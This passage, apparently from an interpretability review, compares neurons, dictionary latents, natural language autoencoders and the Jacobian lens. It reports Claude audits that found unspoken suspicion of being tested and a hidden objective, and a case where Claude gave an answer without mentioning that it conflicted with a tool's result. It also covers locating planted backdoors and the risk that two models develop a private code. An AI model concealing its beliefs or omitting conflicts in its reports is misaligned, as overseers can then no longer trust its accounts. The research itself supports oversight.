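| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are designed to have 10 to 150 active latents. This comparison favours the dictionaries, because researchers usually measure the damage dictionaries cause one layer at a time, while in the neuron test they remove neurons from every layer at once. Even so, a full account of one token in terms of neurons would be very long.

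The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 320 out of 4,096, or 7.8%, leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. Goodfire kept this expert whole, and counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. If the neurons to keep are instead chosen from a single pool that includes the shared expert's, 12% are needed to stay within the same rise in loss.

Expert neurons may also look cleaner than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on what the token is.

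Another objection concerns the text used for testing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that good results on familiar text are not enough, because interpretability is supposed to help predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post calls for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The same objection applies to dictionaries, whose labels and scores also tend to come from ordinary text.

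### Judging neurons by their output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. The neuron's automated description covers only when it activates and doesn't mention the name.

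The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

The 1% figure addresses only part of the old objection to neurons. If the "John" neuron is active, a researcher learns which word the model is more likely to produce, but not whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. Neurons like this should be better for steering than for detection. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is consistent with this. It reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, and that they generally detect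 harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons are also convenient for studying fine-tuning, because each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. A dictionary trained on the base model may fit the fine-tuned one badly, as happened with Gemma 4. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons across the two models to find those behind planted backdoors and emergent misalignment. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

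### Direct comparisons with latents

Early comparisons favoured latents over neurons. Latents did better in the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* also favoured them, finding that it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement.

Newer work on the same agreement benchmark selected MLP neurons using a gradient-based estimate of their causal effect. It found that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour, and that neurons describe the computation as sparsely as latents do. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", small sets of neurons carried out single steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, an AI research organisation, with showing in November 2025 that neuron circuits can be both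 sparse and faithful to the model.

A circuit of 100 neurons is compatible with the much larger numbers in the table. Explaining why a model writes "does" instead of "do" requires only the neurons that distinguish the two answers, while preserving all the model's predictions also requires the neurons used for its other predictions.

Neurons also did much better than latents at changing a model's output language in *CLaS-Bench*. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than principal components did. Cammarata blames old architectures for similar problems in InceptionV1, so the AlexNet result may be weak evidence about current language models.

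### What neurons don't cover

Goodfire's figures and the study of 23 models cover only MLP neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, and even a perfect account of the MLP neurons would leave out what attention adds to the stream. The neuron results therefore weaken the case for dictionaries trained on MLPs, including transcoders, more than the case for those trained on the residual stream.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the residual stream needs compression much more than MLP neurons do, because it has to carry information for many layers in a limited number of dimensions. Superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If this is right, researchers could read MLPs directly but would still need a way to separate overlapping directions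 in the residual stream.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also expects a mixture of tools. He regards MLPs as fairly sparse already and expects other methods to work better for the residual stream and attention, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

### Natural language autoencoders

Neurons and latents both leave researchers with a list of units to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this step with an autoencoder that has a passage of English in the middle instead of a list of latents. It has two parts:

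- **The activation verbalizer** is a copy of the model under study. The researchers put an activation h into its prompt in place of one token's embedding, and it writes an explanation z.
- **The activation reconstructor** is another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstruction.

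An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in place of a token. Training therefore starts with text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer learns to produce a summary from the activation at the end of a text, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. After this training, the two together usually explain 30% to 40% of the variance.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation, and the reward for each explanation is its negative reconstruction error. If three explanations have errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the second more likely and the first less likely. The reconstructor also trains on these explanations to reduce the reconstruction error. The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance, but this isn't directly comparable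 with the figures for most dictionaries because the researchers scale every activation to length 1.

Low reconstruction error doesn't require readable explanations, so the two parts could in principle learn a private code. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model discourages this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

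### Audits of Claude

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language.

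The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They read explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. According to Noqta's summary of the study, this method flagged about 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from a coding benchmark, and under 1% from real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure responds as expected. For example, it fell when they made the tests more realistic.

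In another test, AI agents investigated the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's auditing game. Noqta reports success rates of 12% to 15% for agents with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% for the baselines. The agents could succeed without the training data, which all the successful human teams had.

### A fluent description can be wrong

The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing got worse.

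Training barely penalizes the verbalizer for a false detail that has little effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true statements increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

Researchers can check a statement about the text against the text itself, but they can't check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could add a plausible inference that the model under study never made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of informativeness. Those tests therefore don't meet testingthewaters's proposed standard that an explanation should reveal more than the prompt does.

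The researchers recommend using the explanations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph from dictionary latents and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

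They can also edit an explanation and add the resulting change to the model's activation. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the edit worked about half the time.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that needs neither a dictionary nor a second language model. The Jacobian lens lists the words that a model is ready to say at some point in its processing, whether or not it says them. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the method measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer and averages this over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J_ℓ, and the score of each word for an activation h is given by

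W_U J_ℓ h,

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Unlike the labelling methods that multiply by W_U alone, the Jacobian lens includes the average effect of the later layers.

Some positions give very noisy measurements, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens that groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it was better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They released the code and the lenses. Lenses of this kind can name only concepts that correspond to tokens, so they are less suited to ideas that take a phrase to express.

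### How the methods compare

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Readability | Testing a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | No training, but labels take work | All of the MLP's output, none of attention's | Short descriptions, best for strong activations | Switch the neuron off |
| Dictionary latents | One training run per site | Any site, except for the reconstruction error | Short labels, often poor or missing | Edit the latent and keep the error |
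| Natural language autoencoder | Two large models per layer, plus generated text for each activation | One layer, with 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained | Paragraphs that need no labels | Check against the text, or edit the explanation |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer | Concepts that correspond to tokens | Single tokens | Steer with the token's direction |

Natural language autoencoders take much more compute than sparse autoencoders. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a verbalizer and a reconstructor two-thirds as deep together have about 13 billion parameters, while a *Qwen-Scope* dictionary for one layer of Qwen3-8B has about 0.5 billion. Neuronpedia hosts trained natural language autoencoders for some open models, so users of those models don't have to train their own.

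Neurons and latents also make measurements easier to repeat. Each gives one number per token, so a researcher can set a threshold and count how often a unit is active in a million documents. A natural language autoencoder writes a new passage each time, and a person or a model has to interpret it. In the study of evaluation awareness, a language model did this, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 97% of 186 explanations.

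Anthropic did much of the early work on dictionaries, which were meant to help fully understand models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on this goal, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations and tracing the causes of misbehaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. The change reflects the team's most urgent needs and is not in itself evidence that neurons or written explanations are better units than latents.
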